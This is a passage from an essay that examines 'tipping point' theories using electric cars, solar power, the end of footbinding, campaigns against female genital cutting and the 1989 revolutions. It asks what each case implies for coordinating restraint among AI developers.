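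Norway promoted battery cars before they reached parity with conventional cars, by subsidising buyers and letting them drive in restricted lanes. Meanwhile, battery improvements elsewhere made the cars better and cheaper. Norway also had advantages few other countries have, including plentiful hydropower and no domestic carmakers to object. Lenton dates its tipping point to around 2012. By 2024, battery cars' share of sales in Britain was roughly what Norway's had been in 2015. If Britain followed the same path, battery cars would make up nearly all new car sales there about nine years later.

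In the University of Exeter report, Lenton and his co-editors conclude that mandates, such as a ban on selling new petrol cars or gas boilers after a set date, are generally the most effective way to tip the energy system. A mandate guarantees manufacturers a market, which justifies building bigger factories and so lowers prices for buyers everywhere. Alkemade and colleagues describe a model of electricity, heating, cars and trucks in which coordinated policies, especially mandates, brought tipping points forward by two to eight years.

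Although a mandate is direct control, these mandates count as part of a tipping process because they also make batteries cheaper for other countries, including those that have never passed a climate law.

Based on this record, Alkemade and colleagues judge that solar and wind power have already crossed positive tipping points worldwide, and that electric cars, battery storage and heat pumps have done so in leading markets. They also see potential in green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, and in green ammonia and alternatives to meat. Green hydrogen still costs two to three times as much as hydrogen from fossil fuels, and it will probably need both carbon prices and mandates to compete.

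Lenton and his co-editors also acknowledge "a recent spate of backsliding on commitments" by some countries and industries, including finance. France, Germany and the United States have phased out or weakened their support for electric cars. In the European Union the electric share stayed at around 20% through 2024, and sales in some countries stalled or fell. Sales then seemed to recover, and in Germany they reached a record in the first half of 2025.

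### The case against the label

Some researchers doubt that any of these changes should be called "tipping points". In a 2018 review of definitions, Manjana Milkoreit and colleagues cautioned that using one term in so many ways can hide differences between systems. Milkoreit later warned about overuse of the term in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2022).

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attack on the term in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. They object that a single label now covers ocean currents, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. The word "point" suggests a precision that researchers rarely have. Economists who have studied the data disagree about even the original example, in which white residents of American cities supposedly left a neighbourhood once its non-white population passed a certain share.

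Kopp and colleagues also argue that social changes that look abrupt often have roots going back decades, so crediting the last event leaves out most of the cause. People can tell only in hindsight whether a social change is irreversible. Kopp and colleagues prefer the term "leverage points" for places where an intervention has an unusually large effect, which doesn't assume that a threshold exists.

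Their best example of the problem with calling a tipping point "positive" comes from the oil industry. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure on fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences, which was what climate activists were hoping for.

The history of the British car market supports the point that rapid change builds on years of earlier developments. Alkemade and colleagues take their account largely from the transition researchers Frank Geels and Martina Ayoub (2023). Carmakers began defensive research into electric vehicles in the 2000s, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Around 2015 ministers came to see cleaner transport as industrial policy, and a 2017 strategy introduced grants for car and battery factories. European rules then required carmakers to electrify at least some of their models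 by 2020, and the scandal over falsified emissions tests had weakened the case for diesel. The average range of an electric car rose by 75% between 2015 and 2023, and annual sales targets followed.

The diagram that Alkemade and colleagues adapt from this work has seven reinforcing loops, and the price loop is only one of them. Others run through public attitudes, lobbying and government policy. The two balancing loops are industry lobbying and misinformation. This tipping point is still useful to know about, but it took more than 15 years of legislation to prepare, so it's a poor model for anyone who wants a fast result from a small intervention.

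Abrams and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They already treat thresholds as shifting with conditions, and add that systems show tipping behaviour to different degrees. They rate social thresholds as the weakest of the types they compare, because people can see a threshold coming and move it. Milkoreit and Lenton co-wrote both this paper and the more sceptical one by Smith, Folke and colleagues, so the two camps are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Kopp and colleagues allow that the idea of tipping points may help explain abrupt shifts such as the one to electric cars.

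The reply by Abrams and colleagues preserves the concept of a tipping point but makes it hard to disprove. If the threshold for electric cars shifts with local conditions, almost any outcome is consistent with a threshold existing. When sales don't take off in a country, its threshold can be assumed to have been higher, so the concept needs a test that it could fail.

### What would count as evidence

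An S-shaped curve, in which sales rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, isn't enough to show a tipping point. Sales can follow that curve without any threshold when people hear about a product from their friends, or when a law raises the required share every year.

A better test of the feedback loop would be whether extra sales this year cause extra sales next year, after allowing for changes in policy. Rooftop solar panels cluster in neighbourhoods, and early adoption predicts later adoption next door. But neighbours also tend to have similar roofs and incomes, so clustering alone doesn't prove that they influence one another.

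Testing for a threshold requires specifying it in advance. Forecasts put the purchase price of a mid-sized electric car in Britain level with that of a petrol car by 2026. If parity is the threshold, sales growth there should accelerate sharply at about that time, and an equal price cut should have a much smaller effect in a country still far from parity. If sales in both countries rise steadily as prices fall, price affects sales but there is no tipping point.

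Persistence is the easiest to check, because governments often withdraw support and we can see whether the change continues. Solar power does well on this test. Alkemade and colleagues report that investors in a number of countries now find renewable energy attractive even without subsidies. European electric car sales stalled in 2024 as support weakened, which counts against persistence, although a recovery without new support would count in its favour. Persistence hasn't really been tested in Norway, which has kept raising taxes on petrol cars and hybrids, so nobody can tell how much of the 88% would remain without those taxes.

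There may also be signs before a tipping point. A system close to one often takes longer to recover from each disturbance, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down. From 2020 the market share of petrol and diesel cars in China and Europe showed this pattern before it dropped abruptly, but the pandemic also disrupted the whole car industry that year. Abrams and colleagues warn that such signals are hard to separate from noise in real data, and that they don't appear at all when a random shock or a very rapid change in conditions causes the tipping.

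Any test for tipping should measure whether fossil fuel use is falling, because adding solar power does not cut emissions unless it replaces fossil fuels. New solar power met about 40% of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2024. But total demand grew faster than clean supply, partly because of hot weather and new uses such as data centres, so power stations burned more fossil fuel. Clean power has begun to replace fossil fuels in some places. Fossil generation fell in the European Union in 2024, and Alkemade and colleagues credit clean power with a 1.6% fall in China's emissions in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Still, the growth of solar power could pass every test for tipping while coal use continued for years.

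### For AI, falling costs favour adoption

Falling costs help AI spread, as they did solar panels, and this works against restraint. Revenue from users pays for chips and research, which lead to better and cheaper models that bring in more users. Each time a model becomes cheaper than the existing way of doing a task, another group of businesses has a reason to adopt it, and no government has to subsidise them.

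Restraint on AI means giving up something that keeps getting cheaper and more useful. In the simple model of racing developers, this raises the critical share every year. A subsidy for clean energy can end once clean energy reaches cost parity, but a penalty on racing would have to grow as AI became cheaper and more useful.

The closest climate equivalent is persuading people to drive less while cars improve. Alkemade and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding a product is probably the most sustainable choice, and that walking or cycling is better than driving an electric car. They think such habits could tip, since people copy one another easily. But every threshold they believe the world or a leading market has already crossed involves a replacement technology. They don't claim to cover changes in behaviour fully, and explain that most of the research and money has gone into technologies.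 The best-documented part of the field is therefore the least useful for understanding abstention.

### Could anything on the side of restraint get cheaper?

AI safety methods might also become cheaper as their use grows. Suppose that testing and monitoring add 30% to the cost of an AI model, and customers will pay 10% more for a model they can trust. Developers who care only about profit won't use these methods. But if the extra cost falls by 20% with each doubling of use, it will be just under 10% after five doublings, and even those developers will have a reason to adopt them. A government could start this process by requiring the methods in the models it buys, much as early subsidies started it for solar panels.

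AI safety methods may not match the 20% learning rate of solar panels, however. Solar panels have stayed much the same kind of product for decades, whereas a more capable AI model may fail in ways that its predecessor didn't. If engineers have to redesign their safety methods for each generation, the costs will behave more like those of nuclear power stations. A cheaper safety method may also speed up development, because a company that can sell a trusted product has more reason to build the next one. Safer AI would then be added to dangerous AI without replacing any of it, as happened with clean energy. Cheaper safety methods would amount to restraint only if developers also stopped building the systems they couldn't make safe.

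The cost of verification could fall as well. An agreement to limit training is worth little unless each side can check that the other isn't secretly training a bigger model. If the checking relied on small devices attached to AI chips, manufacturers could mass-produce them and Wright's law might well apply. Visits by expert inspectors would get cheaper much more slowly, if at all. But there is no early market to drive down the price of the devices, because nobody needs to verify a limit that doesn't exist. Governments would have to pay for the first ones before they had agreed on what to check. Cheap verification also gives a country no reason to want a limit. It would matter a great deal to countries that already want one, as a network of chargers does to people who already want an electric car.

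Liability would instead make racing more expensive. If a company is worth $500 billion, and its next model brings in $20 billion a year but carries a 1% annual risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion a year, five times the revenue. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its owners face an expected loss of only $5 billion a year and still come out ahead. Liability can therefore deter accidents that a company could afford to pay for, but it does far less to deter the catastrophes that worry most advocates of restraint.

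Compulsory insurance would close that gap in theory, but requiring full cover would in practice be a ban. An insurer covering the whole $10 trillion would have to charge at least $100 billion a year, which would stop the project, and no insurer has $10 trillion to pay out.

Smaller risks are a better prospect, because insurance has its own reinforcing loop. Alkemade and colleagues point to parts of Florida where homes are becoming uninsurable. Lenders won't offer mortgages on homes without insurance. Similarly, if banks and large customers insisted that AI developers carry insurance, a few insurers who declined to cover a risky kind of system could make it hard to finance or sell. But insurance can also encourage the use of AI, since a hesitant business may go ahead once an insurer bears the risk.

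These arguments all rely on how costs behave in other industries. We have nothing like the decades of price data for solar panels to support them, and a single reliable learning rate for a safety method or a verification device would be better evidence than any of these examples.

The order in which governments introduced climate policies may apply to AI better than the price curves do. Carbon taxes have been hard to pass, so many governments began by supporting clean industries instead, which created companies and workers that stood to gain from stricter rules. A government that wanted the option of limiting AI could similarly start by paying for independent testing, secure hardware and auditing. The parallel is imperfect because a solar company gains when a coal plant closes, while a company that tests AI models would lose its customers if they stopped making new ones.

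## The end of footbinding and the campaigns against female genital cutting

Restraint means giving something up, whereas solar panels and electric cars spread because people wanted them. The best-known case of a society giving something up quickly is the end of footbinding in China. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot and kept it bandaged day and night until it was pointed and about four inches long. Footbinding crippled women, and perhaps one girl in ten died of it. The custom lasted for about a thousand years and then mostly ended within a generation. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained both its long survival and its sudden end with one theory in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), and that theory later shaped campaigns against female genital cutting in Africa.

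### Why families needed a pledge

Parents bound their daughters' feet mainly so that the girls could marry well. A family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter without a husband, so even parents who thought the custom useless kept to it. Mackie calls this a coordination game stuck at the worse of two stable outcomes. China's Manchu rulers failed to abolish footbinding in 1665 despite severe penalties, and another edict failed in 1847.

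In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their Chinese converts, borrowing the idea of a pledge from the American temperance movement. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was crucial because it supplied husbands for other members' daughters. In 1895 Western women founded a national society aimed at the non-Christian elite. A Chinese society followed in 1897 and eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also explained the harm of binding and pointed out that no other country practised it.

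Mackie's model has two thresholds. The first, k, is the size of the smallest group of families who are better off stopping together than they were when everyone bound, even though their children have fewer people to marry. The second, t, is the tipping point, beyond which every remaining family also does better by stopping. Mackie supposes that k is small and t is large. Reformers therefore organise k families first, then campaign to change what people think of bound feet, which lowers t. Once t falls below the number of families already organised, the other families in the marriage market stop too.

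In Mackie's diagram, a single family still does better by binding when membership is between k and t, which contradicts his claim that the temptation to break the pledge disappears at k. The fewer girls are bound, the greater a bound daughter's advantage in the rest of the marriage market. Until the market tips, members need another reason to keep their word. In China, breaking a public pledge damaged a family's honour, and church fellowships enforced the earliest pledges.

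### What ended footbinding?

In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking, the share of bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe girls growing up at each date, since older women's feet stayed deformed. The collapse took about 20 years, but it came 45 years after the first pledge society. The Nationalist government also banned footbinding in 1912, and Mackie accepts that the ban worked in many places.

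The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose then-unpublished work Mackie describes in a footnote, offered a rival explanation based on the value of girls' labour. Footbinding was more common where girls could do useful work with bound feet, such as making textiles at home. Once factories sold similar goods more cheaply, that work lost its value and footbinding declined. Gates's respondents almost never reported receiving propaganda against the practice, so she doubted that the reform societies did much to end it, except perhaps among urban or elite families.

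Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the elites whom villagers copied, and that the two explanations complement each other. He was more sceptical that modernisation in general ended footbinding. Parents still arranged 54% of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938, long after binding had begun to disappear from the cities.

The speed of the change does not show which explanation is right, because cheap factory goods could also have ended footbinding in a district within 20 years. Given Gates's survey, pledges probably did not end the practice in the countryside, where most Chinese people lived. Gates may explain why families wanted to stop, and Mackie why they stopped together.

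### From China to Senegal

Female genital cutting means removing or injuring parts of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no known health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Mackie thought families who practised it were in the same trap as those who had bound their daughters' feet. He cited a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, in which 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish cutting. Yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters.

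Mackie predicted in an article that pledges could help end female genital cutting. In a later chapter, he recalls learning in summer 1998 that villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, had reinvented the pledge without knowing about his article. Nearby villages were making their own. Tostan, the organisation that worked with them, had partnered with UNICEF and the Senegalese government in 1997 to run a three-year education programme in communities across the country.

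Other programmes adopted the same approach. Development workers persuaded families to stop, and when the workers judged that enough had agreed, they held a festival where those families publicly renounced cutting. The declaration was supposed to show everyone else that uncut girls could now marry. UNICEF counted more than 1,900 communities, with about 5 million people, that had made such declarations.

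### The test in Sudan

Nobody had clearly shown that cutting behaved as the theory predicted. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested the theory in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Their manuscript, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, sets out a simple version of it. Two families can arrange a marriage only if they follow the same practice. A marriage brings each family a benefit b, and a family that cuts bears a loss c. The two choices are equally good when the share of families that cut is (b + c)/2b.

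Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. If everyone cuts, each family gets 6, and a family that stops alone gets nothing. The balance point is 70% cutting, so once more than 30% of families have stopped, the rest do better by stopping too. No mixture of the two practices is stable, so communities should have cutting rates close to zero or close to 100%.

Parents may not answer truthfully when outsiders ask about cutting, so the researchers looked for physical evidence. Families in Gezira usually cut their daughters before the girls start school at six, often in the summer just before. They almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and never at any other time in her early childhood. Traces stay on the toenails for several weeks. In 2013 photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 new pupils in 45 communities, and doctors giving the usual school medical asked each girl whether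 she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

One community had an estimated rate of 100%. The other 44 were spread between the extremes with no gap. A statistical model that allowed each community to have a different rate fitted the data far better than one that sorted them into cutting and non-cutting communities. Some communities might have been partway through a change, but if cutting ends as quickly as Mackie's theory predicts, a survey taken at one moment should find few communities at that stage.

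A better objection is that one village could contain two separate marriage markets, one that cuts and one that does not. The researchers therefore tested whether 2,260 adults automatically linked drawings of cut or uncut girls with positive or negative words. Most people scored near the middle, in a single cluster, whereas two opposing norms should have produced two clusters. Some families in every community said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, so coordination did matter to some people, but it did not make their neighbours behave alike.

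The study did not measure whether public declarations work. Sonja Vogt, one of its leaders, told SciDev.Net that the results could well be different elsewhere.

### Why the most willing may be the wrong people to start with

There may be no tipping point even when people care about matching their neighbours. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) showed this in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, using models in which every family wants to conform but families differ in what share of others must stop the practice before they will. How far a change spreads depends on how these thresholds are distributed, as in Granovetter's riot example.

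So it matters whom a campaign persuades first. Suppose ten families all practise cutting. One will stop once one other family has stopped, the next once two have, and so on up to eight, while the last two will each stop only once nine have. The campaign can persuade only one family to stop whatever the others do.

| Family persuaded | Who follows | Families that stop |
|---|---|---|
| The most willing (needs 1 other) | Nobody, because the next family needs 2 | 1 |
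| One in the middle (needs 5) | The families that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 |
| One of the most reluctant (needs 9) | Everyone else | 10 |

A campaign that persuades the most willing families uses its effort on people who were nearly ready to follow others anyway, and relies on peer pressure to change the most resistant. Public declarations run this risk. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich press release that they may simply gather families already inclined to stop and have little effect on those with private reasons to continue.

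Reluctant people are also hard to persuade. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, those most in favour of cutting responded least. People also tend to associate with others who share their views, so a change that starts in one group may never spread beyond it. When Efferson and colleagues added these complications to their model, choosing families at random usually spread the change more reliably than choosing the most or least reluctant. But if most of the population was strongly opposed to the change initially, hardly anyone followed, whichever families the campaign chose.

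A change can also fail because people see it as an attack on their group. In 1956 a council in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many residents regarded the council as a puppet of the colonial government. Thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut one another with razor blades.

### The reply, and what happened later

Within weeks of the Sudan study, the norm theorists Bicchieri and Marini (2015) replied in *Female Genital Mutilation*. They accepted that cutting may not be a way of coordinating marriages, but argued that it still depends on what people expect of one another. Whether or not cutting affects marriage, parents may believe that their neighbours approve of it and will punish a family that refuses. Using data from African countries between 1989 and 2011, they found that changes in cutting were closely linked to social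 expectations but not clearly to economic development. This reasonably defends the importance of norms, but gives up much of Mackie's original claim. Correlations between countries do not show that expectations caused the changes, and a practice can depend on expectations without having a tipping point.

*The role of older women in contesting norms* reports that most people in the communities it studied in Senegal and The Gambia insisted that cutting was neither required for marriage nor a way to marry better. It concludes that the practice persisted because people conformed to a convention among their peers. Pledges in Senegal might therefore have worked for a different reason from the one Mackie first gave.

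The economist Lindsey Novak used data on five generations of women in Burkina Faso and found that some communities had a tipping point, while others had settled at a stable intermediate rate of cutting. In an interview with Koldas (2020), in *Beyond the Tipping Point*, Novak gave the example of a community stuck at 40%, where the remaining families would learn nothing new from a public declaration because they already know that most of their neighbours have stopped. Kudo compared Burkina Faso with Mali and suspects that changed preferences caused the overall decline in cutting.

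Tostan says that evaluations have found significant reductions in cutting in the places where it ran its programme and people made public declarations, and that national surveys can miss local change. Both points are plausible, but communities that choose to make a declaration may already have been changing, and parents who have publicly renounced cutting have an extra reason to hide it from an interviewer. A recent study, *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, describes the declarations as having had "mixed success" and doubts that Mackie's theory fits the community it examined.

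Correcting mistaken beliefs may be more promising, though it too can have unwanted effects. UNICEF's *Getting to zero starts with measurement* describes a trial in Somalia in which people were told how little their own community supported the most severe form of cutting. Two years later, fewer girls had undergone that form, but more had undergone a milder one.

### What an AI pledge would need

Some AI companies have said they would slow down if their competitors did. A conditional promise like this works only if the companies can check one another's compliance and benefit from it.

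Families who signed the footbinding pledge benefited from each other's promise not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A pledge to stop training larger AI models offers no equivalent benefit, because rivals gain from one company's restraint whether or not they have signed. Companies could also promise to share computing capacity or safety research only with others that keep to the limit, and large customers could promise to buy only from companies that comply. Signing would then bring a benefit that a company could lose by cheating.

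Mackie's two thresholds show why checking compliance matters. In the earlier example, a developer earns 100p by holding back and 30 + 50p by racing, where p is the share of developers holding back, so k is 30% and t is 60%. If 40% hold back, each of them earns 40, compared with 30 when everyone races. But a small company that secretly goes back to racing earns almost 50. Because a member can gain by breaking a pledge that benefits the whole group, the pledge will last only if the others are likely to notice and respond.

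Mackie thought pledges would matter more for cutting than for footbinding, because people cannot see whether their neighbours have stopped. Training runs inside data centres are also hard to see, so a public promise alone would not show that a company had stopped. Novak notes that laws against cutting often lead families to do it in secret, and to cut girls at younger ages because it is easier to hide. A limit on AI training without inspections could likewise lead companies to train in secret. Even with inspections, a limit on the largest training runs could lead companies to seek similar gains from many smaller ones, much as some Somali families turned to a milder form of cutting.

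The companies most worried about AI are the easiest to recruit, but their signatures may make the least difference. If anyone could get a commitment from the developer everyone expects to refuse, it would do more to persuade the others.

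## The 1989 revolutions and the 3.5 per cent rule

The anti-footbinding societies worked because families openly declared what they meant to do. In communist Eastern Europe, people could lose their careers or their freedom for such a declaration, so most who disliked the system kept quiet. In the second half of 1989, communist rule collapsed in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. This surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents.

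The countries that had revolutions in 1989 looked stable only months earlier, which gives some hope that a turn to restraint on AI could also come suddenly. But the best-known explanation of why the revolutions were a surprise implies that nobody could have planned their timing.

### Why almost nobody saw it coming

The economist Timur Kuran starts from preference falsification, the hiding of what one wants because of social or professional pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak. A government that most of its subjects despise can therefore look unshakeable. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger, support for the government may collapse. The article came out in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell.

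Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of never*. In his account, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for speaking out or staying silent (the external payoff) against the discomfort of pretending (the internal payoff). The external payoff depends on how many others are speaking out, while the internal payoff differs from person to person. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences. A person's threshold is the level of opposition at which this discomfort outweighs the risk of speaking out. Kuran explains where thresholds come from and why nobody can see them, whereas Granovetter's model of rioters takes thresholds as given.

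Suppose a town has ten residents. A lone protester can expect a punishment of 100 points, and each person already in the street reduces it by 10 points for the next. Residents join once their discomfort at pretending is at least as great as the punishment.

| Town | Discomfort of each resident | Average | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 80, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 0 | 53 | 1 |
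| B | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 0 | 54 | 9 |
| C | 100, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 0 | 74 | 1 |

In town A the first resident protests, which lowers the punishment to 90, but the next most unhappy resident has a discomfort of only 80 and stays at home. In town B that second resident is slightly unhappier, perhaps because the police have arrested her brother, so she joins. The others follow one by one, as in Granovetter's riot, until everyone but the one contented resident is protesting. Town C stays quiet although it is far unhappier than town B, so secret police who judged the risk of revolt by each town's average discomfort would watch the wrong town.

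Once a cascade starts, latecomers have a reason to pretend that they opposed the government all along. Their claims make the opposition look larger, which draws in still more people.

### Leipzig, autumn 1989

Since the early 1980s, a small congregation had met every Monday at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, East Germany, to pray for peace. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989 with banners calling for an open country. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* describes church premises as relatively protected, and until then communist governments had always put down comparable protests by force.

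The crowds then grew very quickly. Nobody counted them, and estimates for the same evening can differ by tens of thousands, so the figures below are approximate.

| Monday | Approximate crowd | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | East Germans were fleeing west in growing numbers |
| 25 September | 6,000 | Hungary had opened its border with Austria to them |
| 2 October | 10,000–20,000 | Refugees in the West German embassy in Prague had won passage to the West |
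| 9 October | 70,000 | Police had beaten protesters on the state's 40th anniversary |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Police had let the previous Monday's march pass |
| 23 October | More than 200,000 | Erich Honecker, the party leader, had resigned |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | Hundreds of thousands had rallied in East Berlin |

The most important evening was 9 October, when the authorities brought in thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. Many marchers feared a massacre, but the order to attack never came. After that, joining the marches was much safer. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The crowd on 9 October was about 0.4% of East Germany's population, and the largest Leipzig crowd was less than 2%.

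In *Who were 'the people'?*, Dale quotes a protester who walked into the crowd alone, shouting "We are the people!", at first quietly and then ever louder. The protester saw the police but felt no fear, much as Kuran's account would predict. Organised dissidents seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Karl-Dieter Opp and colleagues, whose survey research Dale discusses, concluded that opposition groups did very little to get other people to protest. Jochen Läßig, a leader of the opposition group New Forum in Leipzig, recalled that many people signed up but very few could be drawn into political work.

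### What a crowd tells the people watching it

In Kuran's theory, a crowd makes protest safer. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued that crowds also inform people. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, held in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do. In her account, each East German knew something bad about the regime from personal experience but could not tell how typical that experience was. The crowds showed them how many others had also come to think badly of the regime.

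In this account, the effect of a demonstration depends on how its size compares with what people expected. If onlookers expect 10,000 marchers and 70,000 come, they learn that discontent is much more widespread than they thought. If they expect 300,000 and 150,000 come, they learn that the movement is fading, even though this crowd is more than twice the size of the first. A huge turnout can therefore come just before a protest movement collapses.

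Who turns up also matters. Onlookers discount known radicals, who would have marched anyway, and learn more from people with moderate views, such as a foreman who has never complained in public. Lohmann recounts elsewhere that the first cycle of Leipzig protests lasted thirteen Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December. The later cycles had far less effect.

### Moscow and the Hungarian border

Neither theory would have mattered much if the Soviet Union had sent in tanks. Soviet forces had crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, another in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. By 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it clear that he would not use force to keep allied governments in power. The more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

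A change like that lowers everybody's threshold at once. If the punishment for a lone protester in the three imaginary towns falls from 100 to 90, at least nine people end up in the street in every town, including A and C, even if no one becomes any angrier.

After Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria on 11 September, tens of thousands left within weeks. By leaving, they publicly rejected a regime they no longer had to fear, so discontent became visible before the marches were large. But emigration also removed some of the angriest people, who might otherwise have marched first, so its overall effect could have been to strengthen or weaken the protests.

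East Germans had also watched Poland. The independent trade union Solidarity grew out of a shipyard strike in 1980 and gained 10 million members within months. As the Harvard Kennedy School recounts, it survived a crackdown, negotiated partly free elections in 1989 and then led the government. Solidarity's path from the strike to government took nine years, compared with about six weeks for the Leipzig cascade.

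### An explanation that cannot forecast

If thresholds are hidden, experts can explain a revolution afterwards but cannot predict whether or when one will happen. Kuran thought East Europeans had misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising. Someone who has never seen 10,000 people march cannot be sure how he would respond to such a march.

Hindsight makes a collapse look inevitable, because plenty of evidence of old grievances emerges once it is safe to complain. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives a more recent example. Observers thought Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan was immovable until a mass movement brought it down in 2019, and then said it had been weak all along.

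Hidden thresholds also make the theory hard to disprove, much as shifting thresholds do for electric cars. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* avoids this difficulty by using a computer simulation of Kuran's model (2019), in which researchers can set the conditions and see which make cascades more or less likely. The simulation is a good test of the theory's logic, but it cannot show that real East Germans behaved as the model assumes.

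Part of the theory can be tested in advance, however, because a cascade of this kind needs widespread private opposition before anyone marches. Researchers can look for this opposition with anonymous surveys. Campaigners can also make speaking out less risky, for example through legal protection for whistleblowers. Those steps make a cascade more likely, but nobody can use them to make one happen by a deadline.

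### Where the 3.5% figure comes from

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth seemed to offer a threshold that campaigners could see and aim for, which Kuran had said was missing. Chenoweth was at first sceptical of nonviolent protest. At a workshop in 2006, another political scientist, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to test whether it worked. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), the two spent about two years compiling a list of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006.

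The study included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that sought to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak. By that standard, India's independence movement was only a partial success. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

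Chenoweth found the 3.5% figure later, while preparing for a workshop with activists. Every campaign in the data in which at least 3.5% of the population actively participated had won. Chenoweth presented the result in a 2013 talk, and *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019), published by the BBC, brought it to a wide audience. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, the figure refers to the number of people at a single peak event, not the total who took part over the whole campaign.

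The unbroken record covered few cases. Only about a hundred of the original campaigns were nonviolent, and just over half of those won. Chenoweth adds in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so fewer than 30 campaigns could have reached it. If 25 campaigns each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all 25 would still succeed about 7% of the time.

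The cases were also not independent. They include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution, the Baltic states' Singing Revolution and the fall of communism in Albania, which all belonged to the same wave of revolutions and benefited from the same Soviet restraint.

In Kuran's theory, people join a protest when joining becomes safe, so an enormous crowd may be a sign that a government is already losing control. In that case, reaching 3.5 per cent would be as much a result of a movement's success as a cause of it, and a movement that reached that number by other means might not succeed.

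### Exceptions and a falling success rate

Chenoweth has since identified two uprisings that failed despite exceeding the 3.5% threshold, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–14. More than 6% of Bahrain's population took part at the peak, but the monarchy survived. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful protectors. Britain sent troops to Brunei, and Saudi Arabia sent them to Bahrain. In 1989 the Soviet Union did not intervene to save Eastern Europe's communist governments. Two exceptions are too few to be conclusive, but outside military intervention may matter more than a few percentage points of turnout.

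A columnist in The New European also cites the case of Hong Kong, where organisers estimated that two million of its roughly seven million people marched in 2019. The police estimate of 338,000 also exceeds 3.5% of the population. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests, but Beijing imposed a harsh national security law the following year.

Chenoweth calls the 3.5% figure a rule of thumb and says organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as numbers. The movements in the data came before the rule, so none was aiming for 3.5%, and no one knows whether the rule will hold for movements that are. PBS (2023) points out that social media has made a crowd of that size much easier to gather than it was 50 years ago, so such a crowd is now weaker evidence of organisation.

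Nonviolent campaigns in general have become less successful. In a larger set of 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019, Chenoweth found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in the 1990s and fell below 34% after 2010. Their average peak participation halved over the same period, from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Only 8% of armed campaigns succeeded after 2010.

In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the declining success of nonviolent movements mainly on changes in the movements themselves, which relied too heavily on street marches and social media, neglected strikes, and more often had violent fringes. By 2025 Chenoweth was also stressing that soldiers and police had become less likely to change sides, as governments trained them not to and purged those whose loyalty was in doubt. Maksimovic (2026), in *Does nonviolent action still work?*, replies that recent failures reveal an "innovation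 gap" and don't show that the method is obsolete. If Chenoweth's later emphasis is right, better tactics may restore only part of the movements' earlier success.

### From toppling governments to regulating an industry

Campaigners have often applied the rule to aims it never covered. The climate movement Extinction Rebellion based much of its early strategy on it. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, objects that the original data included no campaigns for social change in liberal Western democracies and no nonviolent campaigns from the United States or Britain. Chenoweth said in a 2016 radio interview that nobody yet knew whether the findings held for campaigns on issues such as nuclear weapons or economic reform.

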